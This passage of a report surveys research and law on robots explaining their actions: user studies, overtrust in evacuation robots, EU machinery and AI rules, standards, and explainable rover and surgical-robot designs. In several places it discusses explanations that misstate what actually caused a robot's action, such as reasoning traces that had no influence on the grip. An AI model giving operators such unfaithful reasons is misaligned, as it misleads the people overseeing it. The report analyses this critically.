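where s is the surprise rating. People who were not at all surprised (s = 1) therefore had about a 42% chance of wanting an explanation, which rises to 71% at s = 2 and 89% at s = 3. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 1.93 to 5.62. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the analysis appears to treat 120 answers from 33 people as independent.

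Participants also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation. The examples here show how each might sound in the dishwasher scenario.

| What the robot mentions | Example | Usefulness out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The decisive circumstances | "The dishwasher is closed, and I can't open it while holding cups." | 4.38 |
| The same, plus an unnecessary step | "... After that I'll go to the table." | 4.06 |
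| Many of its current beliefs | "The dishwasher is closed, the cups are on the table, the sink is empty ..." | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | "I'm going to open the dishwasher, fetch the cups, load them ..." | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | "I'm putting the cups away." | 1.59 |
| The action | "I'm going to the dishwasher." | 1.53 |

The goal may have scored low because the person in the kitchen gave the order and already knows the goal, whereas Kaptein and colleagues found that adults preferred explanations that cited goals. An operator who arrives halfway through a job might find the goal the most useful part of the explanation.

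The researchers turned the finding about surprise into a rule for when to explain an action. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions people expect to come next. If the next action in its plan isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list. A robot that starts with empty lists therefore explains each pair of consecutive actions only once. Engineers can fill in the lists beforehand and keep separate ones for each user, since the person who gave an order expects actions that would puzzle a bystander.

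This rule takes little computation, but the researchers haven't tested it on users, and their survey relied on written scenarios and one picture of a kitchen. The rule would also miss much of what matters when a robot applies force. Because lifting normally follows grasping, the robot would treat a lift as expected whether it pressed with 8 newtons or 80. The rule also doesn't account for why the robot chose the action. Once the robot has explained going to the dishwasher first, it won't explain the same move again, even if the door is open this time and the robot has misread its camera image.

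### Finding and fixing a fault

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested whether explanations help people without technical training work out what has gone wrong. Seventy people watched a simulated robot fail to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They had to identify the cause of each failure and a remedy, first for six failures without help, then for 12 more with one of four kinds of explanation or none.

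The simplest explanation stated only the failed action, such as "Robot could not find the object." Others added the circumstances ("because the object is hidden from view"), the last step the robot had completed, or both. People who learned the circumstances improved more at identifying causes than people who learned only which action had failed. They also improved more at choosing remedies than people who got no explanation.

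Das and colleagues recommend giving both the circumstances and the last completed step, but the comparisons they report don't show that adding the step made a significant difference. Each group had only 13 to 15 people. The researchers had also excluded 10 others who got every answer right without help, so the results may not apply to experienced operators.

Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, ran a similar test closer to industrial work, using videos of a simulated inspection robot, and analysed 238 sets of responses. Participants identified each fault, read the robot's explanation and identified the fault again, rating their confidence both times. Explanations that included the circumstances, such as a low battery, made people more accurate. When the explanation gave a longer account of what the robot had done but left out the circumstances,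 accuracy fell slightly, though not significantly, yet people became more confident. This is worrying because an operator who is sure of a wrong diagnosis has less reason to look for the right one.

Both studies gave people true explanations and then asked questions that the best explanations answered directly. Someone who reads that the robot "was low on power" can pick out a low battery as the cause without understanding much about robots. The results are still good evidence for including the circumstances in an explanation, but they can't show whether people would notice a wrong one. Operators will encounter wrong explanations, since even HEXAR's sometimes included a false fact.

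Asking people to predict a robot's next action is a harder test, because the explanation needn't contain the answer. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predicted a software agent's future actions more accurately when given explanations of its behaviour. A language model wrote these explanations using a simpler model of the agent, which the researchers built by observing its actions. Explanations can therefore help people predict an agent even when the reasons given are not the ones it acted on. Such explanations may be enough for routine supervision, but they could fail in an unusual situation where the simpler model no longer matches the agent.

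The evidence is mixed on who or what should write the explanation. Das and colleagues trained a small neural network to write explanations word by word and tested it with 41 people, using failures in an office that the network had not encountered in training. People did about as well with its explanations as with handwritten ones, but with only 12 to 15 people in each group, a substantial difference could easily have gone undetected.

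The more fluent writing of larger language models may not benefit users. Love and colleagues cite a user study in which people found generated explanations less understandable and trustworthy than ones from a template. Templates can be clumsy. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) inserted names from a robot's behaviour tree into fixed sentences and got results such as "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw". An operator can still learn from this sentence which step failed and what prevented it.

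### What trust ratings measure

Explaining its actions can make a robot seem more human without making it seem more capable. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022), 92 people watched two simulated robots play a complicated version of tic-tac-toe. In two of the three groups, one robot explained its moves and the other only announced them. The explanations had no significant effect on how competent, intelligent, likeable or safe the robots seemed, but the robot that gave them seemed more lively and human-like. A neural network chose that robot's moves and separate software then justified them using 12 handwritten rules, so the reasons people were given had played no part in choosing the moves.

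In *Influence of Different Explanation Types on Robot-Related Human Factors* (2024), people generally gave high ratings to a navigating robot's explanations that cited constraints and low ratings to apologetic ones. This fits the earlier finding that people want reasons in more situations than they want apologies.

Trust can also rise when people can't check a robot's explanation. In the firefighting game from *When Robots Say No*, the robot told some players only "I'm busy" and told others that it had to help someone leave the building first. Average trust at the end was 6.2 out of 10 in the first group and 7.9 in the second. The longer message was true, but the players didn't know that, so a false one would presumably have restored their trust just as well.

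### A guide dog that describes the route

A robot can also give people the information they need to choose for themselves. Hayamizu, DeFazio and colleagues (*From Woofs to Words*, 2026) built a four-legged guide robot that does this for blind people. If its handler says "I'm thirsty", planning software works out routes to places such as the kitchen and the water fountain. A language model then describes each route, including how long it takes and how many doors the handler must open. After the handler chooses, the robot leads the way and describes the surroundings as they go.

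Hayamizu and colleagues analysed ratings from six legally blind people, each of whom walked to a conference room under three conditions. In one, the robot spoke only to agree on the destination. In another, it also described the surroundings, and in the third it described both the surroundings and the planned route.

| Statement, rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | Destination only | With surroundings | With surroundings and route |
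|---|---|---|---|
| The language interface is useful | 4.33 | 4.67 | 4.83 |
| The robot is helpful compared with other aids | 3.50 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| The robot can guide me safely | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.83 |
| I would prefer a guide dog for this task | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.67 |

People found the robot more useful when it told them more, but they didn't feel safer. The safety rating fell so little that, with six people, one person lowering one answer by a point could explain it. As the statement in the last row is worded, a higher number means that people leaned more towards a real dog, although Hayamizu and colleagues interpret the result as a preference for the robot. A hidden operator steered the robot for safety, so the ratings don't cover the robot's own navigation.

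The researchers tested the effect on decisions only in simulation, with GPT-4 playing the blind person. When the robot said how much travel each destination required, GPT-4 consistently chose the closer of two or more suitable destinations, and the average walk fell from 73 to 55 metres. At the speeds Hayamizu and colleagues assumed, 2.5 words a second for conversation and 0.3 metres a second for walking, the longer conversation took about 12 extra seconds and the shorter walk saved about 59. Recording which route a person chooses is a better test of an explanation than asking whether they liked it. However, this test covered only three requests, and GPT-4's choices may not match those of a blind person, who might sensibly prefer a longer route with fewer doors.

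### Following a robot that has already been wrong

An explanation that makes people more willing to rely on a robot is dangerous if they already rely on it too much. In a 2016 experiment, Paul Robinette and colleagues asked 42 volunteers to follow an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, described in Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*). With some volunteers, the robot went into the wrong room and circled it twice. With several, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

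The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway the volunteers had used to enter. Robinette reported that all of them followed it, no matter how badly it had performed before. Volunteers questioned its directions only when it also made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

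Unlike that experiment, a later one tested explanations. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) placed people in a virtual office with a robot that led them in a figure of eight on the way to a meeting room. When an emergency began, a crowd ran towards one exit and the robot pointed to another that was equally far away.

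| The robot's message | People who followed it |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| A request to follow | 22% |
| The request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Compared with no message, the message about the closest exit nearly quadrupled the share of people who followed the robot, a statistically significant increase, even though the robot's exit was no closer than the crowd's. "Because I am a robot," which gives no real reason, raised the share from 12% to 25%, but that increase was not significant. Nayyar and colleagues overstate this result when they write in their abstract that even uninformative messages make people more likely to follow. The figure for no message also came from an earlier experiment with the same setup. In a second test, no more people followed the robot after a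 much longer explanation than after a short one, and the longer explanation added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation.

The virtual office results don't yet establish that explanations make people gullible. Both exits led out of the building, so nobody came to harm by following the robot. A guide's knowledge of the exits is also a relevant reason to follow it, even if it took a silly route earlier. More than half of the participants didn't follow the robot even after the most persuasive message.

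But a virtual emergency may understate how readily people follow a robot in a real one. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during a physical experiment without warning the participants, and about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. This result isn't directly comparable with the one from the virtual office, where the robot had to compete with a running crowd and had already made mistakes. Still, the 2016 researchers had also noted that people in earlier simulations, unlike their own volunteers, distrusted a robot after it made mistakes. They suggested that people under time pressure may treat a robot as an authority figure.

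*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) argues that simulations of emergencies need support from real-world experiments because people behave differently when they feel threatened. Physical emergencies are hard to stage, so *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) proposes virtual reality as an alternative. For calmer situations, online studies may be enough. In *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task*, Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld (2024) tested explanations in person with 24 people and got results consistent with an earlier online study.

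Unlike an evacuee, an industrial operator has training, a stop button and usually more time. Those differences should make blind reliance less likely, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Measuring better supervision

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which compared several kinds of explanation in a study of 286 people, points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether an explanation works. Average trust is a poor measure for safety-critical work because trust should rise when a robot is reliable and fall when it isn't. A higher average therefore doesn't show whether operators trust the robot when they should.

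A more direct test is to show operators a mix of sound and faulty plans and count how many of each they approve. Suppose an experiment with 80 sound plans and 20 faulty ones gave these results.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans approved | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Faulty plans approved | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 82 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

With explanations, the operators approve six more faulty plans and refuse six fewer sound ones, so they make the same number of correct decisions as they do without explanations. If the robot works near people, the result with explanations is much worse, because a faulty plan can injure someone, while refusing a sound one only loses some time. An explanation clearly improves supervision if operators approve fewer faulty plans without refusing more sound ones. If they refuse more of both, the researchers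 have to weigh the harm prevented against the work delayed.

Overall accuracy is even more misleading when faults are rare. An operator who approved every attempt by the Mercedes-Benz kitting robots would be right 96% of the time but miss every fault. Researchers can add more faults to an experiment, but participants who keep finding faults will probably be more alert than someone watching a robot that nearly always succeeds. Some sessions should therefore be long and include few faults.

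The experiment also needs some misleading explanations. For example, a robot might plan to lift an oily lid with too little force and tell one group of operators that it expects a friction coefficient of 0.5, which they could check against the oil they can see on the lid. It could tell another group only that it has chosen the safest grip. If both groups approve the lift equally often, the friction estimate didn't help operators catch the mistake. A third group could receive an empty reason, like "because I am a robot", to show how much hearing any reason at all persuades operators.

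Confidence ratings are useful if researchers compare them with accuracy, as Robb and colleagues did. After a good explanation, operators should be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. If confidence rises equally in both cases, the ratings don't help a supervisor decide which diagnoses to recheck.

With a moving robot, researchers also need to record when the operator acts, because an operator may correctly identify a mistake only after the arm has hit something. The better measure is whether the operator stopped the arm before contact. For repairs after a failure, researchers should record whether the robot then completed the task, how many attempts it needed and whether the repair caused new damage.

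## What law and standards require robots to explain

European law will soon require some machines to tell operators what they are going to do and why, although researchers have barely tested whether explanations improve operators' decisions. The requirement is in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 to most machinery sold in the EU, including industrial robots. Most other rules require less, usually information about the machine before anyone uses it or a record that an authority can inspect after an accident.

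### What the robot will do, and why

The clause is in the ergonomics section of Annex III, which contains the safety requirements for machines. Manufacturers must minimise the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress, taking at least seven principles into account. The last principle concerns machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, such a machine should respond to people appropriately and communicate its planned actions, "such as what it is going to do and why", in a way that operators can understand.

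The clause concerns planned actions, so it gives operators a right to a justification before the robot acts, but no right to an explanation afterward. If a robot drops a lid, for example, the clause doesn't require it to tell the operator what happened.

The regulation's definition of an operator includes anyone who installs, runs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine. Passers-by aren't operators, but they may get a warning sound or light before the machine starts if the operator can't check that the danger zone is clear and the controls can't prevent a start while someone is in it.

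Lawyers could read the clause in two ways because "why" appears only in an example. It may require reasons, or a manufacturer may be able to comply just by projecting the arm's next movement onto the floor. The second reading fits the words "such as" better. But if a robot asks operators to approve its lifts, the manufacturer would have trouble arguing that reasons aren't relevant.

It is also unclear which robots the clause covers, because "self-evolving" is not among the 38 terms the Machinery Regulation defines in its main text. A robot that keeps learning at work clearly qualifies, but one running a vision-language-action model that stopped learning before delivery might not. A robot controlled by a behaviour tree that engineers wrote almost certainly doesn't. The clause may therefore exclude the robots that can most easily give accurate reasons and apply mainly to those whose stated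 reasons are hardest to trust.

Manufacturers of robots that use learned policies also have a possible defence. The safety requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the machine only has to come as close to it as possible. A manufacturer could argue that nobody can yet extract faithful reasons from a learned policy. That might excuse a robot that can't explain why its network chose a certain grip, but it wouldn't excuse one that fails to announce the lift or the force limit its designers set.

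### Records for the authorities

The regulation's other duties to inform people or keep records mostly ask for less than a reason.

| Duty in the Machinery Regulation | Moment | Recipient | Reason or information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicate planned actions | Before | Operators | A reason, but only as an example |
| Warn before starting, in some cases | Before | People in the danger zone | Information |
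| Identify the software needed for safe operation | At any time | Not specified | Information |
| Record safety-related decisions and keep the data for one year | After | National authorities, on request | Data on how the software decided |
| Log interventions and safety software versions for five years | After | National authorities, on request | Information |

Autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless trucks in a warehouse, may also need a function that lets a supervisor follow their movements remotely and alerts the supervisor to danger. This function informs the supervisor while the machine is acting, but it does not have to give reasons for the machine's actions.

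The record of decisions comes closest to a post-hoc account, but it covers only software that performs a safety function in machines with self-evolving behaviour. It wouldn't normally cover a robot's choice of which bracket to pick up, but it might cover the choice of grip, because the same section requires that no piece held by a machine should fall. If the manufacturer treats grip control as a safety function, the robot that dropped the 12-kilogram lid would need a record of how it set its grip force at 150 newtons.

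The operator would have no right to see that record. The regulation requires the record "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. The regulation doesn't settle whether a manufacturer may use the same data to answer operators' questions, so keeping a separate log for operators would be safer.

The European Trade Union Confederation illustrates the problem with an imagined case in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. A forklift's AI braking system fails to detect a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver has to brake. Neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record they could use to find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Under the Machinery Regulation, an authority could ask for a record of the decision if the forklift counts as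 self-evolving and autonomous, but the driver could not.

### Which robots the AI Act covers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems must log events automatically, and their providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Before an organisation uses a system, the provider must supply instructions for interpreting its outputs. Where applicable, the instructions must describe any features that help explain those outputs. The design must also let the people overseeing the system understand its limits, override it and stop it.

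None of these duties requires a reason for each action. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by certain decisions can afterwards ask the organisation that made them to explain the main elements of the decision and the AI's role in it. But this right applies only to a separate list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and managing workers, and doesn't cover a robot's choice of path or force.

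A robot can also be high-risk if AI is a safety component in a product that needs an independent safety assessment. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties for such products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It also moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where almost none of those duties apply directly.

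| System | Do the AI Act's high-risk duties apply? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Factory robot with an AI safety component | Through future additions to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Surgical robot with an AI safety component | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Automated car | Through vehicle law, which must take them into account | No single date |
| Software that assigns warehouse work according to workers' behaviour | Directly, with the right to an explanation | 2 December 2027 |

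Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates don't depend on technical standards being ready, so companies shouldn't plan for another extension.

The Digital Omnibus requires the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, reflecting the AI Act's rules on logs, instructions, human oversight and reporting serious incidents. The list omits Article 26, which requires the organisation using a system to keep logs and tell workers about the system. This omission could matter in a factory, where the employer may hold the robot's logs and the manufacturer may have no access to them. The one-year record of safety decisions would fill only part of that gap.

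The postponed AI Act duties wouldn't have applied to machinery before August 2028 anyway, which weakens the trade unions' complaint that the period until then is a "two-year limbo". Their concern about what the duties will contain is more serious, because nobody yet knows how fully the Commission will carry them over. The Machinery Regulation's record of safety decisions is at least a partial equivalent of the AI Act's logs, so the unions overstate the gap when they write that the regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations.

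The Digital Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that assists an operator by explaining a robot's plans arguably should still count if the operator relies on it to approve a lift, because a false explanation could lead to an injury. The manufacturer would then have to treat errors in explanations as safety failures.

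Having an operator approve a robot's actions doesn't exempt it from the high-risk rules either. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human oversight is a condition for compliance and doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk.

### IEEE 7001 and its levels of transparency

IEEE 7001-2021 is a voluntary standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, published by the engineering association IEEE. Alan Winfield, who co-proposed the ethical black box, chaired the group that wrote it. The standard sets transparency levels from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. A robot can therefore score well for one audience and badly for another.

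The levels for users, applied to the robot that puts brackets in trays, look roughly like this.

| Level | What the user gets | For the kitting robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information on how the system works, with example scenarios | A manual showing what happens when a bracket slips |
| 2 | Interactive training | A simulator for practising stops and corrections |
| 3 | An explanation of the latest action, on request | "Why did you go back to the bin?" |
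| 4 | An explanation of what the system would do in a given situation, on request | "What would you do if the bin were empty?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanation adapted to the user | Brief reasons for an experienced operator, more detail for a new one |

A robot that comes with the manual, the simulator and a button that explains its last action, but can't answer hypothetical questions, reaches level 3 for users. It would reach a much lower level for accident investigators if its log contained only "grasp failed".

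That robot could still fall short of the Machinery Regulation, because its button explains the most recent action and the regulation covers planned ones. A robot that announces each lift with a reason might satisfy the regulation but lack a button that would earn it level 3. A manufacturer therefore can't treat meeting either the standard or the regulation as proof of meeting the other.

IEEE 7001 describes transparency as honest information about the causes of an action, in a form that the audience can understand. A readable reasoning trace would not meet this description if it had no influence on the robot's grip. Pressing the explanation button wouldn't reveal the problem, so an assessor would have to test separately whether the trace reflects what caused the action.

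### ISO 10218 and industrial robots

ISO 10218:2025 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation around it. They deal with stopping functions, speed, operating modes and the reliability of safety controls, rather than with how a robot explains its actions. Part 2 now also includes limits on contact between robots and people, which used to be in a separate document. The standard calls for manufacturers and installers to supply warnings and instructions, so the people who set up and use the robot get information before it starts work.

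ISO 10218 doesn't require robots to give reasons for their actions. This is understandable because the standard developed around machines that follow programmed paths, and a speed limit protects people even if the robot's account of its plan is wrong. But a company can follow ISO 10218 closely without doing anything to meet the clause on planned actions.

In the United States, the national standard for industrial robots, ANSI/A3 R15.06, adopts ISO 10218, and no federal law sets a general requirement that robots explain their actions. Great Britain's machinery rules derive from the older EU directive, which had no clause on explaining why a machine acts. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) says the government's February response to a consultation on the new EU regulation signals significant changes. British manufacturers that sell robots in the EU will have to meet the EU regulation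 regardless.

### Automated cars and medical robots

Cars and medical devices have their own safety laws, which concentrate on what companies report after an incident.

| Machine | What the company provides afterwards | Recipient | Reason or information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car, EU | Recorder data under UN rules | Authorities and investigators | Information, with some reasons from a fixed list |
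| Automated car, UK | Information that officials request | Regulators and incident inspectors | Information, from which inspectors look for causes |
| Automated car, US | Reports of certain crashes | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Information, including a description of the crash |
| Medical robot, EU | An incident report, then the findings of an investigation | National authority | The cause, if the manufacturer can find it |
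| Medical robot, UK | Much the same | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | The cause, if the manufacturer can find it |
| Medical robot, US | An incident report and an evaluation of the cause | Food and Drug Administration | The cause, if the manufacturer can find it |

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into effect in 2027, also makes it an offence for companies to withhold certain safety information or give false information. Its inspectors investigate to reduce future risks and don't assign blame, which should make companies more willing to describe faults candidly. The act doesn't require the car to explain anything to its passengers.

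Medical rules more directly require an explanation of what caused an event, but the manufacturer provides it, often weeks later. A surgeon whose robot stops during an operation gets an alarm or an error message. Current surgical robots mostly follow the surgeon's hand movements, so they make few choices that need explaining. They will make more if they begin to plan cuts or stitches themselves.

Under US law, software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so it wouldn't cover a robot that steers by camera. In 2024, regulators in the US, UK and Canada made a joint, non-binding recommendation to tell users about the logic of medical devices that use machine learning, when that information is available.

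Surgical robots in the EU may also have to meet the "why" clause. EU medical device law applies machinery requirements to devices that are also machines, wherever those requirements are more specific than its own. It refers to the old machinery directive, but under the Machinery Regulation such references will point to the new text. The regulation excludes cars and other vehicles that fall under the EU's approval rules for road vehicles, as well as some machines for nuclear sites.

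### Whether an inspector could test for a reason

EU product laws usually set broad goals and leave the details to harmonised standards, technical documents that manufacturers can follow to be presumed compliant. In its *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for standards on self-evolving machines, robotics and human-system interaction, including "cognitive workload, interface and communication". The priority work was due by 20 January 2026, and follow-up work is due by 2034. None of the entries for these standards mentions reasons or explanations.

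Work on the standards is running late. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), participants raised concerns in April that existing standards only partly covered the new requirements, especially on AI and cybersecurity. They also discussed whether the regulation makes seat belts compulsory on mobile machinery. National representatives warned that a guide could offer an interpretation, but courts would follow the legal text. Lawyers could also dispute the "why" that the regulation mentions in brackets.

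The chapters approved so far in the Commission's official guide to the regulation don't cover the communication of planned actions or the one-year record of safety decisions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the expert group approved four chapters on 5 November, on cybersecurity, seating and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The draft on AI safety functions still lacked full approval in October. The guide won't be legally binding even when complete.

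Manufacturers object to having to comply before they know what counts as compliance. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups asked for a delay to the cybersecurity requirements, including the five-year log of software versions, because the requirements were unclear and lacked harmonised standards. As of April, the Commission was not planning a delay. The duty to explain planned actions is much vaguer than the duty to keep that log.

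The unions argue that standards can show manufacturers how to meet a legal requirement but "cannot create a protection that the legislation itself does not guarantee". If the law doesn't clearly require a reason, a later standard that requires one will be easier to ignore.

It is reasonable to keep the law general, because a rule that made every robot state its friction estimate would suit a gripper but make no sense for a robot mower. Giving operators too many reasons could also add to their stress, which the ergonomics section is meant to reduce. But general wording works only if someone eventually specifies the details. Until then, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to consider the state of science and technology. A manufacturer could reasonably use IEEE 7001 for this, if it also deals with planned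 actions.

An inspector can already test some of these duties, such as whether the robot keeps its decision data for a year, whether a message appears before the arm moves, and whether the message describes the movement that follows. Testing whether the message is "comprehensible" is harder, because nobody has set a pass mark. The regulation doesn't state how many operators must understand the message, or what they should be able to do after reading it.

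The clause also doesn't expressly require the reason to be true. An inspector who checked only whether the message was easy to understand would probably accept "I am using 150 newtons because that is the safest grip", even if the network had chosen the force based on the metal's shine. A false message that put someone in danger could breach other safety requirements, but the inspector would first have to discover that it was false.

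Before a robot goes on sale, its manufacturer assesses whether the robot tells operators enough about what it plans to do and why, usually with no outside inspection. Machine learning systems that perform safety functions and have self-evolving behaviour need an independent assessment, but for a typical industrial robot this covers only the safety system.

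## Designing and testing explanations for hazardous work

A requirement such as "the robot shall explain its actions" won't help manufacturers assess their robots, because almost any message would satisfy it. For a testable requirement, engineers need to specify who will ask, how long that person has, how much detail they can use, how often the answer may be wrong, and what the robot does if it has no answer.

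### Turning a need into a requirement

Luckcuck and colleagues, who study robots for nuclear sites, argue that engineers should collect these details from a representative sample of the people who will depend on the explanations. They cite a study in which Hazel Taylor and other researchers gave 16 people from the nuclear sector scenarios, asked what they would want to know, and compared the answers with the way people explain things to one another. Asking about scenarios is a sensible way to start, but a sample of 16 can easily miss a need. If one worker in ten needs to know how old a radiation reading is, there is a 19% chance (0.9¹⁶) that nobody in a random sample of 16 does. The answers also can't show whether the information would improve anyone's decisions.

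People may also give the answers they think they should. Few operators would admit to approving routes without reading the reasons. Luckcuck and colleagues mention one way round this, which is to ask people about short fictional situations instead of directly about their principles.

Guidance from the University of York distinguishes between end users, who need to understand individual decisions, and developers, who generally need to understand how the whole model works. For operators, *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* describes a model with three levels of detail: what the robot is doing, why, and what will probably happen next, including the chance of failure. An operator rarely has time to take in all three while the robot is moving. The requirements for a rover that inspects drums of nuclear waste might look like this.

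| Moment | Who asks | Time available | Detail needed | If there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a route | Operator | Minutes | The route, the reason and the main risk | The rover doesn't start |
| Moving near a drum | Operator | Seconds | The next movement | The rover stops, if stopping is safe |
| Restarting after a stop | Operator | Minutes | What caused the stop, and whether it has gone | The rover stays where it is |
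| Checking a safety rule | Inspector | Hours | The rule and the beliefs that triggered it | The rule counts as untested |
| Investigating an accident | Investigator | Weeks | The original records | Investigators work from the raw data |

Engineers can calculate how long a message can be. Suppose a rover is 3 metres from a drum and will reach it in 6 seconds at half a metre per second. If the operator takes 1.5 seconds to press the stop button and the rover needs 1 second to halt, 3.5 seconds remain for reading. An operator who reads four words a second could read 14 words in that time, but would have no time left to think. The message could be "Turning left, passing 40 centimetres from drum 12", but not a full account of the route.

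### A rover designed to explain itself

In 2022, Luckcuck and colleagues proposed a waste-store rover that would measure radiation at a series of waypoints and keep a set distance from the drums. They hadn't built it and listed implementation as future work.

The design centres on a component called the Central Executive, which has two parts. A belief-desire-intention agent makes the main decisions, such as which waypoint to visit next, and an explainer answers questions about them. All the rover's information passes through the Central Executive. Other components may communicate directly to avoid delays, but only if they send the Central Executive the same information at the same time. The design limits neural networks to narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in images.

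When the rover changes its route to avoid an obstacle, the explanation can include the sensor reading and the rule against collisions as well as the agent's belief. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the supposed obstacle, which would be valuable because an operator can't check the sentence "there is an obstacle ahead" on its own. If the picture shows only a shadow, the operator can correct the rover.

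To answer "Why can't you go there?", the explainer also starts a dry run, in which the agent tries out an instruction while the rover stays still. Engineers would probably have to modify an existing agent to do this, and they would need to make sure that a dry run can never move the wheels. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that testers could use the same function in a simulated environment before connecting the software to a robot.

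An inspector could use dry runs to test whether the agent accepts an instruction to go to each forbidden waypoint. If it accepts one, the inspector has found a missing rule without endangering anyone. But each dry run tests one instruction under the rover's current beliefs, so the result might change after someone moves a drum.

Formal verification can cover the other cases. GWENDOLEN is a language for programming such agents, and a tool called Agent Java PathFinder can exhaustively check a GWENDOLEN program against a stated property. For the rover, one property might be that, for any waypoint X,

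always (believes(X is too close to a drum) → not intends(go to X)).

The tool searches for any possible run of the program that breaks the rule. Twenty true-or-false beliefs have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations at a single moment, too many for an inspector to try by hand. The check happens before the rover starts work, so it doesn't slow the rover down. It examines the code the rover will run rather than a simplified copy.

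The proof covers the rover's decisions but not whether its beliefs are true. If its map shows a drum half a metre from its real position, the rover can obey the rule and still hit the drum. The neural network that recognises obstacles has not been proved correct either. The design makes it easier to find which belief was wrong, but engineers still have to test the sensors and the map separately.

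Because the Central Executive both makes decisions and explains them, a crash would also leave the operator without its account of what happened. A separate recorder and stop control would preserve the evidence and protect the drums.

### What a surgical robot's instructions leave out

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a surgical robot that states its next step in words. The robot carries out the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal, and succeeded without human intervention on all eight gallbladders in its test. These came from pigs and were outside the body, so the robot didn't have to cope with bleeding or breathing. Eight successes are also compatible with a fairly high failure rate, since a robot that failed 31% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

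One neural network writes the instructions and another turns them into movements. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a report by DeepLearning.AI, the first network examines recent camera images every three seconds. It produces a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube", and a corrective one, such as "move right arm to the right". It also sets a flag that determines which of the two the second network receives.

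The second network takes the instruction as input, so a person can redirect the robot by changing the words. The Robot Report describes spoken corrections such as "move the left arm a bit to the left". As with a reasoning trace, researchers would still have to test how closely the robot's movements follow the text.

The instructions describe what the robot is about to do, but not why, how hard it will pull, or its confidence that it has found the right duct. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates policies for surgical robots, the task "cut cystic duct" requires the left arm to pull the gallbladder while the right arm places the scissors between the second and third clips, draws the duct a few millimetres away, and then cuts. A surgeon who read only the three-word instruction couldn't tell whether the robot had chosen the right gap between clips.

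A correction can also hide the mistake that prompted it. In one recording on the *SRT-H* project page, the robot is about to put a clip round two tubes instead of one, and the first network corrects it. A surgeon who heard only "move the right gripper away from me" wouldn't learn that the robot had nearly clipped the wrong tube. At 2.5 words a second, that instruction also takes 2.8 seconds to say, and by then the next one is almost due. It would be better for the robot to pause before each clip or cut, outline on the screen the tube it has identified, and wait for approval.

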